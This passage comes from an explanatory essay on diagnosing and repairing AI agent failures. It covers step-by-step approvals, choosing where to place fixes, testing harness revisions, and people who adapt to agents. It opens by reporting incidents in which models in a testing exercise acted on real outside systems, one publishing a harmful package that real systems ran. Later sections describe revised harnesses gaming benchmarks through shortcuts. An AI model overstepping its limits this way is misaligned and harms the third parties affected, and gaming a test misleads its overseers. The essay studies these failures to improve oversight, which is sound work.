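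| Claude Mythos 5 | Reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet | Decided that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered |
| Internal research model | Found that the system had no connection with the exercise | Concluded that it was real and stopped |

Anthropic judges the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This is reasonable by the re-run criterion, since a sealed environment would have kept every run away from real companies. The judgment fits the Opus 4.7 runs least well, because once that model had recognised a real system, the false prompt no longer fully explained its actions, and the model should have stopped. Anthropic replies that the model took the real company to be part of the exercise, but Anthropic's detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

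Mythos 5 is a harder case because it never concluded that the internet was real. It published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasons for thinking this was a simulation were poor, and included the date on the computers, which was 2026. Anthropic accepts that the model's behaviour fell short whatever it believed, and plans more training. If a model knows an action would be wrong in a real environment, it should require strong evidence that the environment is not real before acting.

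Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped. But each model faced a different exercise with different clues, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether newer models are safer, and Anthropic itself urges caution. Anthropic also says that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. An engineer could at least test this claim by repeating the exercises on a simulated internet, with and without that statement in the prompt.

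Anthropic has an interest in how people classify these incidents, and its post compares them favourably with OpenAI's. Independent access to the transcripts therefore matters. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and about a month later it was still planning one. In the meantime, it temporarily halted some training and tightened its security, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

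### Approving each step without approving the result

Lemkin and Yue both tried to keep control by telling the agent to wait for permission. Even a harness that enforced such a rule perfectly would not prevent every harm. Huang points out that users describe a task, but systems ask them to approve individual operations, and the harm appears in the combined outcome. A log might therefore contain 47 approvals without showing what the approved operations would do together.

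Suppose a traveller asks an agent to replace tomorrow's flight with a cheaper one. The agent asks permission to cancel the existing booking so it can use the credit, and the traveller agrees. It then asks permission to buy the cheaper ticket, and the traveller agrees again, but that flight has just sold out. Both approvals were sensible, but the traveller now has no flight, an outcome they never approved.

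Huang uses this gap to explain the Replit and OpenClaw incidents, but it fits them only loosely. Lemkin had forbidden any change to the code and Yue had approved no deletions, so blocking individual operations could have prevented both losses. The gap matters most in systems where such blocks already work.

One remedy is to have the user approve the intended end state before the agent begins. Huang also cites a framework from Google DeepMind under which nobody should give an agent a task unless software can verify the outcome. Anthropic's exercises show that this is not enough. Software can easily verify that a model has found hidden text, but the damage was to companies unrelated to that goal. An approved outcome therefore has to specify what must not change. For the traveller, that would be "keep the old seat until the new one is confirmed". For an inbox, it could be a maximum number of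 deletions before the agent has to ask again. The harness would have to keep that count outside the model's context.

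## Choosing where to make the fix and checking that it worked

A failure can be fixed somewhere other than where it was caused, so knowing the cause does not determine what to change. For example, sorting the search tool's results by price prevents the model's plain mistake in version (d) of the flight booking. If an outside company runs the faulty search tool in version (a) and refuses to fix it, the operator can also search a second source or train the model to doubt short lists.

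This is possible because several parts of an agent can do the same job. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how developers can train a capability into the model, supply it through the context, write it down as a reusable procedure or program it in ordinary code. For example, it makes little sense to train a model to add up a column of figures when it would still make occasional mistakes and a few lines of code will get the sum right every time.

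### From a tested cause to a place for the fix

An operator can make a fix in five places:

- **Model training:** train the model further, or replace it with one trained differently.
- **Harness:** change what enters the context, what the software checks, or when a run stops.
- **Tool or data:** change what the agent receives from its environment.
- **Instructions and permissions:** change what the agent is told to do and what it is able to do.
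- **Human review:** have a person approve an action or a result.

The following questions, taken in order, lead from a tested cause to one of them:

1. **Could the failure do serious harm before a lasting fix is ready?** If so, remove the permission or require approval now, and continue with the other questions.
2. **Did the agent lack something it could not have known?** Supply it at the point where it went missing. That is the tool if the tool never returned it, the harness if a summary dropped it, and a form or a question if the user never said it.
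3. **Can ordinary code do the step, or check it exactly?** Put sums, sorting and fixed limits in the tool or the harness.
4. **Does a clearer instruction prevent the failure in repeated runs?** If so, keep the instruction. If a single violation would be serious, enforce the rule through permissions as well.
5. **Does the model still fail on varied tasks with sound input?** Replace it or train it.
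6. **Does a serious risk remain that no software can check?** Use human review.

If a question leads to a part the operator does not control, the next best choice is usually the nearest part they do control. For the missing flights, question 2 leads to the search tool, and the second source is the fallback. For the unstated bag, question 2 leads to asking about luggage. For the plain mistake, the engineer can stop at question 3 as long as users want the lowest price. If users also ask for things that no tool can sort by, such as a pleasant place to change planes, the engineer has to go on to questions 4 and 5.

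| Kind of failure | First-choice fix | Sign that the fix is in the wrong place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns incomplete data or hides its state | Tool: return everything, or report what is missing | The agent receives complete data and still chooses wrongly | Work for the tool's owner; longer replies |
| Context loses a constraint or holds an old value | Harness: keep constraints outside summaries; reread values before acting | The failure continues when the context is complete and current | More text and more tool calls |
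| User leaves out something important | Instructions or a form: ask when the options differ | Users answer more questions and get the same results | Users' time |
| Model gets an exact step wrong | Tool: do the calculation or sorting in code | Each new kind of task needs another special rule | Code to maintain |
| Agent crosses a clear limit | Permissions: block the action | The agent reaches the same result another way, or cannot do permitted work | Valid actions refused |
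| Agent builds on its own faulty work | Harness: test each piece before the next one starts | Work passes its own tests but later tasks still fail | Slower runs; tests to write |
| Model judges badly in many settings | Training or a different model | The failure disappears when someone corrects the input | Data, computing and a full retest |
| Harmful action that software cannot judge | Human review of the whole result | Reviewers approve nearly everything | Delay and attention |

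The procedure depends on having tested the cause, because the trace alone may fit two causes that need different repairs. A failed tool call, for instance, might come from a timeout or from wrong arguments. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, prove that studying existing evidence has a limit. Let *λ* be the prior probability of the first cause, and let *β* measure how alike the evidence would look under both causes, from 0 (it reveals the cause) to 1 (it looks the same). The chance of choosing the wrong repair is then at least:

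*λ*(1 − *λ*)*β*²

If two causes are equally likely and their overlap *β* is 0.8, an engineer will choose the wrong one at least 16% of the time, however carefully they read the evidence. New experiments can lower this minimum. If two further checks each have an overlap of 0.3, an engineer who weighs all the evidence perfectly will choose wrongly at most 3.6% of the time (½ × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3).

### Surroundings first, or the model first

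The usual advice is to fix the harness around the model before training the model itself. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) lists the parts of a harness that engineers can edit, including prompt templates, tool specifications, configuration files and checking scripts. An engineer can change one of these in an afternoon, read the change line by line and undo it if it does harm. Training takes data and computing power, and nobody can read the result line by line. Many operators rent their model from a provider and can replace it but not train it.

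Training can also tie a model to one harness. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), on an agent for live-stream shopping, warns that a model which has memorised one version of its harness goes out of date as soon as the harness improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a test on planning chemical syntheses in which developers trained a model on runs from a richer harness than the one it would use in deployment. The training left its success rate unchanged at 12%. Models trained this way kept calling tools that the deployment harness didn't have until they ran out of turns.

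The case for fixing the model is that a special rule covers only the situations its writer foresaw, so the same weakness reappears in the next setting and needs another rule. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. A language model repeatedly revised the harness of a very small model, and the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It eventually included a list of likely locations for 47 kinds of object. The agent then solved every task used in the revisions, but the harness no longer called the small model.

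*Ecdysis* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that repair a defect in the harness from changes that accommodate one model's weakness. It treats a failure that recurs across different tasks as better evidence of a harness defect than a single failure. This is reasonable but insufficient, because a weak model also repeats its mistakes. When the system relied on recurrence alone, 75.61% of its changes accommodated the model. The share fell to 45.45% when several instances of a language model first debated each proposed change. Running a comparable model in the same harness is a more direct test, as it is for failures that begin in the context.

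Adding rules to work around a model's weaknesses makes sense if the operator expects to keep the model for a while. It helps to mark these rules as temporary and record which weakness each one covers. For most failures, the right place to start is the model's surroundings, such as its tools and context. Fixing the model itself becomes the better option once the same weakness has needed separate rules in several unrelated tasks.

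Sometimes the harness and the model both have to change. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent whose harness was changed to accept several clicks at once. The change slightly raised the best result the agent could achieve, but actual results fell because the model had not been trained on the new format. After training with the new harness, the model did better than it had with the old one, so an engineer who tested the change only before that training would have wrongly rejected it.

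### Selecting helpers for the observed failures

In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether fixes work better when they match an agent's actual failures. They first ran an agent without help. Language models then sorted its failures into four classes: breaking business rules, misreading complex tool outputs, misunderstanding the context and stopping too early. Another model chose a small set of helpers for the main classes, such as a memory of the user's recent messages or a helper that extracts the relevant rules. The helpers add text to the agent's context before it decides what to do.

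The table shows the share of customer-service tasks in τ-bench that each agent solved on an average attempt. "All helpers" is an earlier system that uses a fixed set of helpers for every agent:

| Model | Airline: none | Airline: all helpers | Airline: selected | Retail: none | Retail: all helpers | Retail: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 30.0% | 37.6% | 17.2% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
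| Qwen3-14B | 18.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.4% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 38.0% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 43.5% | 38.8% | 44.2% |

Agents did better with selected helpers than with the full set in all eight comparisons, and in four of them the full set did worse than no helpers. This is probably because every helper adds text that the model has to read. But Qwen3-32B did best on the airline tasks with no helpers, so selecting helpers did not always improve results.

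The paper's headline gain of 27% comes from a different benchmark, where Qwen2.5-72B rose from 7 of 30 tasks (23.3%) to 15 (50.0%). In the table, adding helpers raised scores by an average of about 6 percentage points on airline tasks and 8 on retail tasks. Saeidi and colleagues chose the helpers by analysing failures on the same benchmarks, so results on new tasks could be lower. All the helpers ran on Qwen2.5-72B, so the smaller models had help from a larger one. The stated overhead of about 30% is the helpers' share of the text generated, but in total Qwen3-32B's agent generated more than twice as much text as it did without helpers.

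### Changing the harness and the model together

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between the two kinds of fix. A language model reads failed runs and attributes each failure to either a part of the harness or the agent's model. It proposes small changes only for the harness failures. The researchers then collect runs with the improved harness and train the agent's model on the good ones.

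They tested this on competition mathematics, which the models solved with the help of a Python interpreter. Averaged over two models and three contests, accuracy changed as follows:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harness designed by people, no training | 54.2% |
| Revised harness, no training | 58.5% |
| One round of harness changes and training | 73.5% |
| Two rounds | 78.9% |

Harness changes alone added 4.3 points, and most of the remaining gain appeared when training was added. No version combined training with the original harness, so the possibility that training alone would have achieved nearly as much cannot be ruled out. The extended case study also revised the harness using one of the three test contests, so part of the gain may come from fitting the test.

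That case study shows how a sensible fix can fail. Over 22 versions, the system repaired a crash and made the runs much faster. It then added instructions specific to mathematics, which conflicted with the model's usual way of reasoning and lowered accuracy by about 16.5 points. Because the system had saved every change separately, it was able to restore the earlier version.

### Which controls would have reached 95 failures

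A company with a limited budget may prefer general safeguards to a separate fix for each failure. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner", examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see which controls could both have noticed the fault and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Control | Failures it would have reached | Failures where it was the most direct control |
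|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Goal, scope and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Check of the agent's beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Saved checkpoint | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The judge comes first because the evidence was usually available. In 68 of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. Even when a coordinating agent detected a loop, it typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

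Checkpoints do badly because saving a state does not detect faults. Even if something else had detected the fault, restoring the agent's own state to just before it occurred would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. An operator who relies on checkpoints therefore also has to correct such faults before restarting.

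These figures come from a language model that judged from the traces where each control could have acted. Nobody ran the agents again with the controls in place, so the figures don't measure how often the controls would have worked. A judge that reads the right evidence can still decide wrongly, as Kaynar and colleagues' first answer checker often did. The low score for human review is also weak evidence about deployed agents, because in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system, which left little for a person to stop.

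### Checking that the fix worked

Most plausible fixes fail. In the VERSE experiments, Wang and colleagues had a language model edit a coding agent's harness and name the failing tasks each edit should fix. Only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next run. When the model could try a draft edit before submitting it, the draft fixed a targeted task in 17 of 170 trials.

Because a single pass may be luck, VERSE counts a task as fixed only after the agent passes it twice in a row. If an unchanged agent has a 28% chance of success, as in Canale and Soulis's control runs, it will still pass twice in a row about 8% of the time. The stricter rule also misses real improvements, since a fix that raises success to 70% will pass twice only 49% of the time. Important decisions therefore still need a full comparison of success rates. Repeated runs also show whether the agent is dependable. With its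 selected helpers, Qwen3-32B solved 40.5% of the retail tasks on an average attempt but only 12.2% on all five attempts.

The engineer also needs to know what the fix broke. *AgentDevel* (2026) counts the tasks that changed from fail to pass and those that changed from pass to fail, and uses both counts to decide whether to release a new version. If *f* is the number fixed and *b* the number broken, a rough test of whether the gain is real is:

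*z* = (*f* − *b*) ÷ √(*f* + *b*)

An edit's score is its net gain (tasks fixed minus tasks broken) divided by the square root of the total number of tasks it fixed or broke. A score above about 2 is unlikely to be chance if the tasks are independent. An edit that fixes 15 tasks and breaks 5 scores 2.2, while one that fixes 30 and breaks 20 has the same net gain of 10 but scores only 1.4. The edits submitted in the VERSE experiments fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, which gives 0.8, so as a group they brought no clear improvement. Those counts include only changed results that appeared again in a second run, and half of all changed results did not.

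Co-Harness accepts a harness change only if the targeted failure becomes less common and performance on other cases does not fall. The rule is sound, but applying it with one run per case would reject nearly half of all harmless changes, because chance lowers a score about as often as it raises it. An operator can avoid this by repeating the runs and deciding in advance how large a drop to tolerate.

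Cases that used to succeed deserve particular attention when a coding agent writes the fixes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave such agents a series of requests on the same software. The most common first failure, at 37% to 55% depending on the model, was a change that did what was asked but broke something else. In most of these cases, the agent broke a feature it had added for an earlier request. The test for each fix therefore has to stay in the collection after the fix is finished. *Chronicle* (2026) shows how to build such a test from a recorded incident by running the new code at chosen steps and using the recording for everything else.

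The tests have to exercise the behaviour that changed. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs that language models made to programs after an update to software the programs relied on. Tests with typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. Similarly, an engineer who has repaired the search tool in version (a) should test it on a day with more than ten flights, because even the broken tool would pass on a quieter day.

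Testing a fix on unseen tasks shows whether it works beyond the cases that prompted it. Ding and colleagues examined 21 sets of harness revisions that had clearly raised scores on the tasks used to develop them. They disabled the shortcuts they could find, such as a rule that favoured an answer choice that was often correct, and measured how far each score fell. On average, the shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for another 14%. In five of the 21 cases, the revised harness did worse than the original on unseen tasks.

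Testing a change on unseen tasks of the same type may not show whether it works more broadly. In the VERSE experiments, an existing method for revising harnesses raised scores by 5.2 points on new Python tasks but by only 1.2 points on newer tasks that were mostly in other programming languages. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore develops each change on five benchmarks from different fields at once and also tests the result on five others.

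A fair comparison gives the original agent the same resources as the revised one. If a fix mainly provides more attempts, the original agent should get more attempts too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared automatic harness revision with making five attempts and letting the model choose the best. On 89 command-line tasks, averaged across three models, the original harness scored 68.2%, five attempts scored 72.3% and the revised harness scored 67.4%. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7% with the revisions. Revision did much better on long games that gave detailed feedback.

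The engineer should then label and count the remaining failures, in case the fix has exposed new ones, as it did in Song and colleagues' medical tasks.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures and rerunning all of it whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. A fix made for one model may also help others, but by very different amounts. *Harness^2* (2026) tested a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash, unchanged, on three other models. On coding tasks, it added 17.3 points for GLM-5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved harnesses tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Its own harness added 5.6 points, while those from two rival methods added 1.4 and 0.2.

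Each temporary rule is also worth testing by running the new model without it. A rule that made up for the old model's weakness may now only lengthen the context or block useful actions. Removing a rule that limits what users or outsiders can make the agent do requires more caution, because people may have learned ways around it that a fixed set of tests does not include.

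## How the analysis changes when others adapt to the agent

Sorting a flight list by price stops the agent in versions (b) and (d) from choosing a more expensive fare, and replaying every recorded search would confirm this. But if millions of travellers used such agents, airlines would have a reason to advertise a low basic fare and charge more for bags. Version (c), in which the lowest fare is a bad buy, would then become more common. The recorded searches could not reveal this change, because airlines set those prices before the agent began sorting by them.

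Ordinary failure analysis assumes that if the agent were changed, everything around it would still respond as it did in the log. This is a safe assumption for a search tool that returns only ten flights, since it will return ten whatever the agent does with them. The assumption fails for an *adaptive actor*, a person or system that changes its behaviour in response to the agent's behaviour. Customers, sellers, fraudsters and other companies' agents can be adaptive actors.

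### What replay measures

Let *p* be the agent's policy, meaning how it acts in each situation, including any rules in its harness. Let *b*(*p*) be how the others behave once they are used to that policy, and let *V* be the value of the results to the operator. The log shows policy *p* facing behaviour *b*(*p*). If the operator considers a new policy *p*′, a replay of the log estimates:

*V*(*p*′, *b*(*p*)) − *V*(*p*, *b*(*p*))

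Deployment delivers something else:

*V*(*p*′, *b*(*p*′)) − *V*(*p*, *b*(*p*))

The gap between the two values, *V*(*p*′, *b*(*p*′)) − *V*(*p*′, *b*(*p*)), is the effect of the others' adaptation. It is zero if nobody reacts, and otherwise it can be positive or negative. More replays do not reduce it, because every replay uses the old behaviour. A user simulator that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones doesn't remove it either, because it can answer a new question from the agent but cannot learn over several weeks which answers get a refund.

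Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured both parts in an experiment with 1,893 people. Each person made at least ten attempts to describe a picture so that an image generator would reproduce it. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The researchers later ran descriptions from both groups through both models. The table shows the change in how closely the images resembled the target, on a standard similarity score:

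| Who wrote the descriptions | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Replaying the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 shows only about half of the full gain. The other half came from the users, who wrote descriptions 24% longer on average when they had DALL-E 3. These longer descriptions did not clearly improve results on DALL-E 2, so the adaptation helped only with the better model. The full gain is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and both models are now old. An operator can use the same design for an agent that answers single requests, but it is harder to use for long conversations because a user's second message depends on the agent's first reply.

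### A refund rule that claimants learn

In that experiment, replay understated the benefit of the change. In the following invented example, replay gets the direction of the effect wrong. A shop's agent handles refund claims for goods that arrived damaged, and customers send a photo as evidence. In one month the agent receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It pays all 900 honest claims and 60 of the false ones. An engineer finds that the photo did not show the order number in 50 of those 60 cases, and proposes requiring every photo to show it.

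When the engineer replays the month's claims under the new rule, wrongful payments fall from 60 to 10. The rule also refuses 27 of the 900 honest claims because the customers photographed only the broken item. After the rule takes effect, 40 of the 50 false claimants it blocked learn to include an order number, so the agent makes 50 wrongful payments a month.

The shop could instead have the agent check each claim against the courier's delivery record, which notes the parcel's condition at the door. Claimants cannot alter this record. Suppose this rule would have stopped only 35 of the 60 wrongful payments and would also refuse 27 honest claims:

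| Rule | Wrongful payments | Honest claims refused | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Order number in photo, by replay | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Order number in photo, after claimants adapt | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Delivery record, by replay | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| Delivery record, if nobody finds a way around it | 25 | 27 | 52 |

If all wrong decisions count equally, replay predicts that the photo rule will prevent 23 of them a month, but in use the rule adds 17. Replay also ranks the photo rule above the delivery record, although in use the photo rule is worse than having no new rule.

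The engineer was right that a missing check let those 50 claims through, but the prediction was wrong because it assumed the photos would not change. The engineer could have seen the danger without forecasting exactly how many people would adapt. The photo rule does more good than harm only if fewer than 23 of the 50 claimants learn to comply, which seems unlikely when complying takes a minute.

Honest customers adapt too. If all 27 learned to show their order number, the photo rule would leave 50 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than with no rule. Customers cannot correct a mistaken delivery record in the same way, so the shop would need to let them appeal. False claimants may also get around the delivery record without altering it, for example by claiming for damage inside an intact box. If eight or more of the 35 succeed, the delivery record rule is no longer worthwhile.

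### What economists and computer scientists have shown

Economists met this problem when governments began to use statistical models fitted to past data to compare policies. Lucas argues in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons are invalid. The models describe how people decide, but people's best decisions depend on the policy they face, so a new policy changes the relationships in the model. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

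His best-known example concerns inflation. Sellers who see the price of their own goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = *k* × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and that sellers expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, so higher inflation seems to raise output. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, sellers come to expect it. Actual and expected inflation are then equal, and the extra output disappears.

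Lucas accepts that the same models forecast well in the short term, which makes their failure easy to miss. A model of customer behaviour that accurately predicts next month's claims under the current rule may still be useless for choosing a new rule. Lucas shows that relationships can shift, but not by how much in any particular case.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies similar reasoning to rules that accept or reject people. It models the problem as a game in which one player publishes a rule and the other, the person being classified, can then change the facts that the rule examines, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the person makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The publisher wants to classify people correctly by their original facts.

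Their example is a school that selects children by the number of books at home, because it correlates with success at school. Parents can easily buy books that nobody will read. Suppose the school wants families with at least 50 books, and any family would buy up to 100 more to get a place. A threshold of 50 admits everyone. A threshold of 150 works, because a family with 50 books will buy another 100, while a family with 40 will not buy 110. But the families the school wants now have to buy up to 100 useless books. In the refund example, an order number in a photo is as easy to supply as a few books, so it separates honest from false claims only until people know that it matters.

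Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best possible rule when the cost of a change is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They also tested their approach on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. They simulated that adaptation, so the test does not show how real spammers would respond.

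*Performative prediction* is a broader theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Nobody is trying to deceive the bank. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the theory does not model what people want and assumes only that their behaviour changes smoothly with the model in use.

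The usual response to changing behaviour is to retrain the model on new data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles down if:

*ε* × *β* ÷ *γ* < 1

Here *ε* is how strongly the data shift when the model changes, *β* is how sharply the loss function's slope can change, and *γ* is how strongly the loss penalises departures from the best model. Each round of retraining changes the model by at most this fraction of the previous change. If the fraction is 0.5, the changes at least halve every round, but if it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

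A refund agent could get into such a cycle if it can closely examine only one kind of claim each month, either damaged goods or missing parcels. It examines the kind that had more false claims in the previous month's log, but the people making false claims then switch to the other kind, so the best choice according to the log is always wrong for the month ahead.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. All such methods converge to a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model, but the model at that point may be a bad one. For example, if an agent treats every claimant with such suspicion that honest customers stop using the shop, most of the remaining claims will be false, and the data will appear to justify the suspicion.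 *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which methods for finding stable points arrive at the worst possible model. Steady results after several updates therefore do not show that the agent is working well.

### Hostile, self-interested and cooperative adaptation

People adapt to agents for different reasons, and the reason affects both the error in a replay and the best response to it:

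| Kind | What the other party wants | Example | Usual error in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | The agent to do harm or to fail | An attacker rewords a hidden instruction after a filter blocks it | Overstates the benefit of a fix |
| Self-interested | The best result for themselves | A customer learns which photos earn a refund | Either way |
| Cooperative | The task to succeed | A user learns to mention luggage | Often understates the benefit, but overstates it if users check less |

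A hostile actor will look for whatever weaknesses a fix leaves, so the operator should judge the fix by those weaknesses, not by how many recorded attacks it would have stopped.

Self-interested actors may do no harm. A loan applicant can raise a credit score by opening unneeded credit cards or by paying off debts, but only paying off debts makes the applicant a safer borrower. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), many people improve when real improvement is easy, but when it is very difficult, everyone who responds at all chooses manipulation. An operator can therefore influence which response it gets. For example, if the shop accepts ordinary returns without argument, a customer who dislikes a purchase has less reason to claim that it arrived broken.

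Some people act in their own interest by trying to trigger a particular reaction from a system. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes ride-share drivers who log off together so that the pricing program detects a shortage and raises fares, then return to collect the higher fares. An engineer examining the program would find that it had responded correctly to the supply it measured.

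Cooperative adaptation usually helps, as in the image experiment, but a harness can interfere with it. A third group used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 silently rewrote their descriptions first. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it often added details or altered what the user meant. Jahani and colleagues point out that such rewriting can disrupt what users are learning. It may help in tasks where users care less about an exact result.

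Well-meaning users can also undo an improvement by trusting the agent more. Suppose a booking agent makes a mistake in 10% of bookings, and users check 80% of bookings and catch every mistake in them. Mistakes then remain in 2% of bookings. A better model halves the agent's mistakes to 5%, and a replay with the same checking predicts that mistakes will remain in 1%. But if users now check only 40% of bookings, mistakes remain in 3%, more than before the improvement. These figures are invented, and whether users relax this much has to be measured in each case. Checking less may still be reasonable, because it saves users time.

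### Consequences for diagnosis and testing

Past failure rates become a poor guide to future ones once a change gives others a reason to act differently. Economists sometimes illustrate this with Fort Knox, the American gold store. Nobody has ever robbed it, largely because the guards deter people from trying, so its record doesn't show that the guards are unnecessary. Similarly, an operator who finds that a limit on refunds blocked no claims last year cannot infer that removing it would be safe, because the limit may have deterred people from making such claims.

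Failures that are rare in the log can become common after someone discovers how to cause them. Suppose an odd phrase makes an agent skip a check, and the phrase occurs by chance in one conversation in 10,000. An engineer who reads 1,000 random conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers then share the phrase and use it in one conversation in 100, the failure becomes a hundred times more frequent with no change to the agent. Before the phrase spreads, engineers who rank repairs by how often each failure has occurred will put this one near the bottom. A better ranking would be based on how much someone could gain by causing each failure on purpose and how easily they could repeat it.

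A test of a new rule has to give the other side time and a reason to respond. A one-week trial of the photo rule would mostly measure behaviour claimants learned under the old rule. A trial on a random 5% of claims could also mislead, because a refused claimant might try again and get the old rule. Applying the rule to every customer in one region for several months would be more informative. The shop could also tell testers the rule and pay them for each false claim that succeeds. This gives a pessimistic estimate, because most customers are less determined than a paid tester. Results from earlier rule changes are useful too, and Lucas recommends using them to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule.

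In negotiation, a generous agent can look successful in a single exchange, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation.

Sometimes a failure has no faulty step to find. After claimants adapt to the photo rule, a typical trace shows a photo with an order number, a correct check and a payment that the policy allows. The failure persists because a false claim earns a refund for a minute's work. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a similar problem among agents that never communicate. Many assistants, each working for a different user, share a service that limits the number of requests. If the service is overloaded, each assistant can improve its own chances of being served by asking more often, which worsens the overload.

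Each assistant's trace would show sensible persistence, and correcting one assistant would hardly change the outcome. Competing programs that gather training data have taken down some small code-hosting sites by sending too many requests. Such cases resemble Leveson's system accidents, in which every part works as intended. The fix is to change each participant's incentives, for instance with a quota for each user or a charge for each request.

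### When the ordinary analysis still works

A replay remains a good guide as long as the others adapt slowly. If false claimants need two months to learn the photo rule, the rule prevents 46 wrong decisions in that time, or 23 a month. It then adds 17 a month, which cancels the early benefit before the end of the fifth month. An operator who replaces the rule before then keeps some of the gain. Lucas warns against relying on such delays because some responses are immediate. When a government announces a temporary tax, for example, people keep spending much as before because they know it will end. A short evaluation also leaves out losses that build up slowly.

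The operator can try to stay ahead by updating the agent faster than people adapt. Zrnic and colleagues show that people still act strategically when this happens, but in a different way. Spammers facing a filter that stays the same for months write messages that get past the current version. If the filter retrains every few hours and they change their messages weekly, their best plan is to anticipate how it will react. This isn't always bad for the operator, and in one standard type of prediction problem both sides do better when people have to anticipate the updates.

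Small stakes also limit adaptation. In the model used by Hardt and colleagues, nobody makes a change that leaves them worse off overall. A customer is unlikely to spend an hour learning how to get a $2 refund. But the total stake is what matters, because one method might work on a thousand claims, and a customer who publishes it saves everyone else the hour.

People also adapt less when they get little feedback. Most theories assume that people know the rule exactly, but in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) they have to estimate it from examples. An agent that refuses a claim without giving a reason reveals less than one that says the order number is missing, but honest customers then can't correct their claims. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

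Secrecy also makes people's responses harder to predict. Lucas argues that outsiders can predict how people will react to a policy only when those people understand it. A shop that hides its refund rule may therefore delay customers' adaptation, but it will be less able to predict how they eventually adapt. Making the delivery-record rule public does little harm, because knowing about the record does not help a false claimant change it.

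## Agents among bargainers, attackers and other agents

Studies of agents among other actors differ in how far the other side can adapt. Some use fixed scripts, some use agents that respond within one deal but remember nothing afterwards, and a few involve people who can learn what works and come back. The third column of this table therefore matters for reading the results:

| Setting | Models | How the other side behaved |
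|---|---|---|
| Two agents negotiate a car sale | Qwen3-235B on both sides | Responded within one negotiation |
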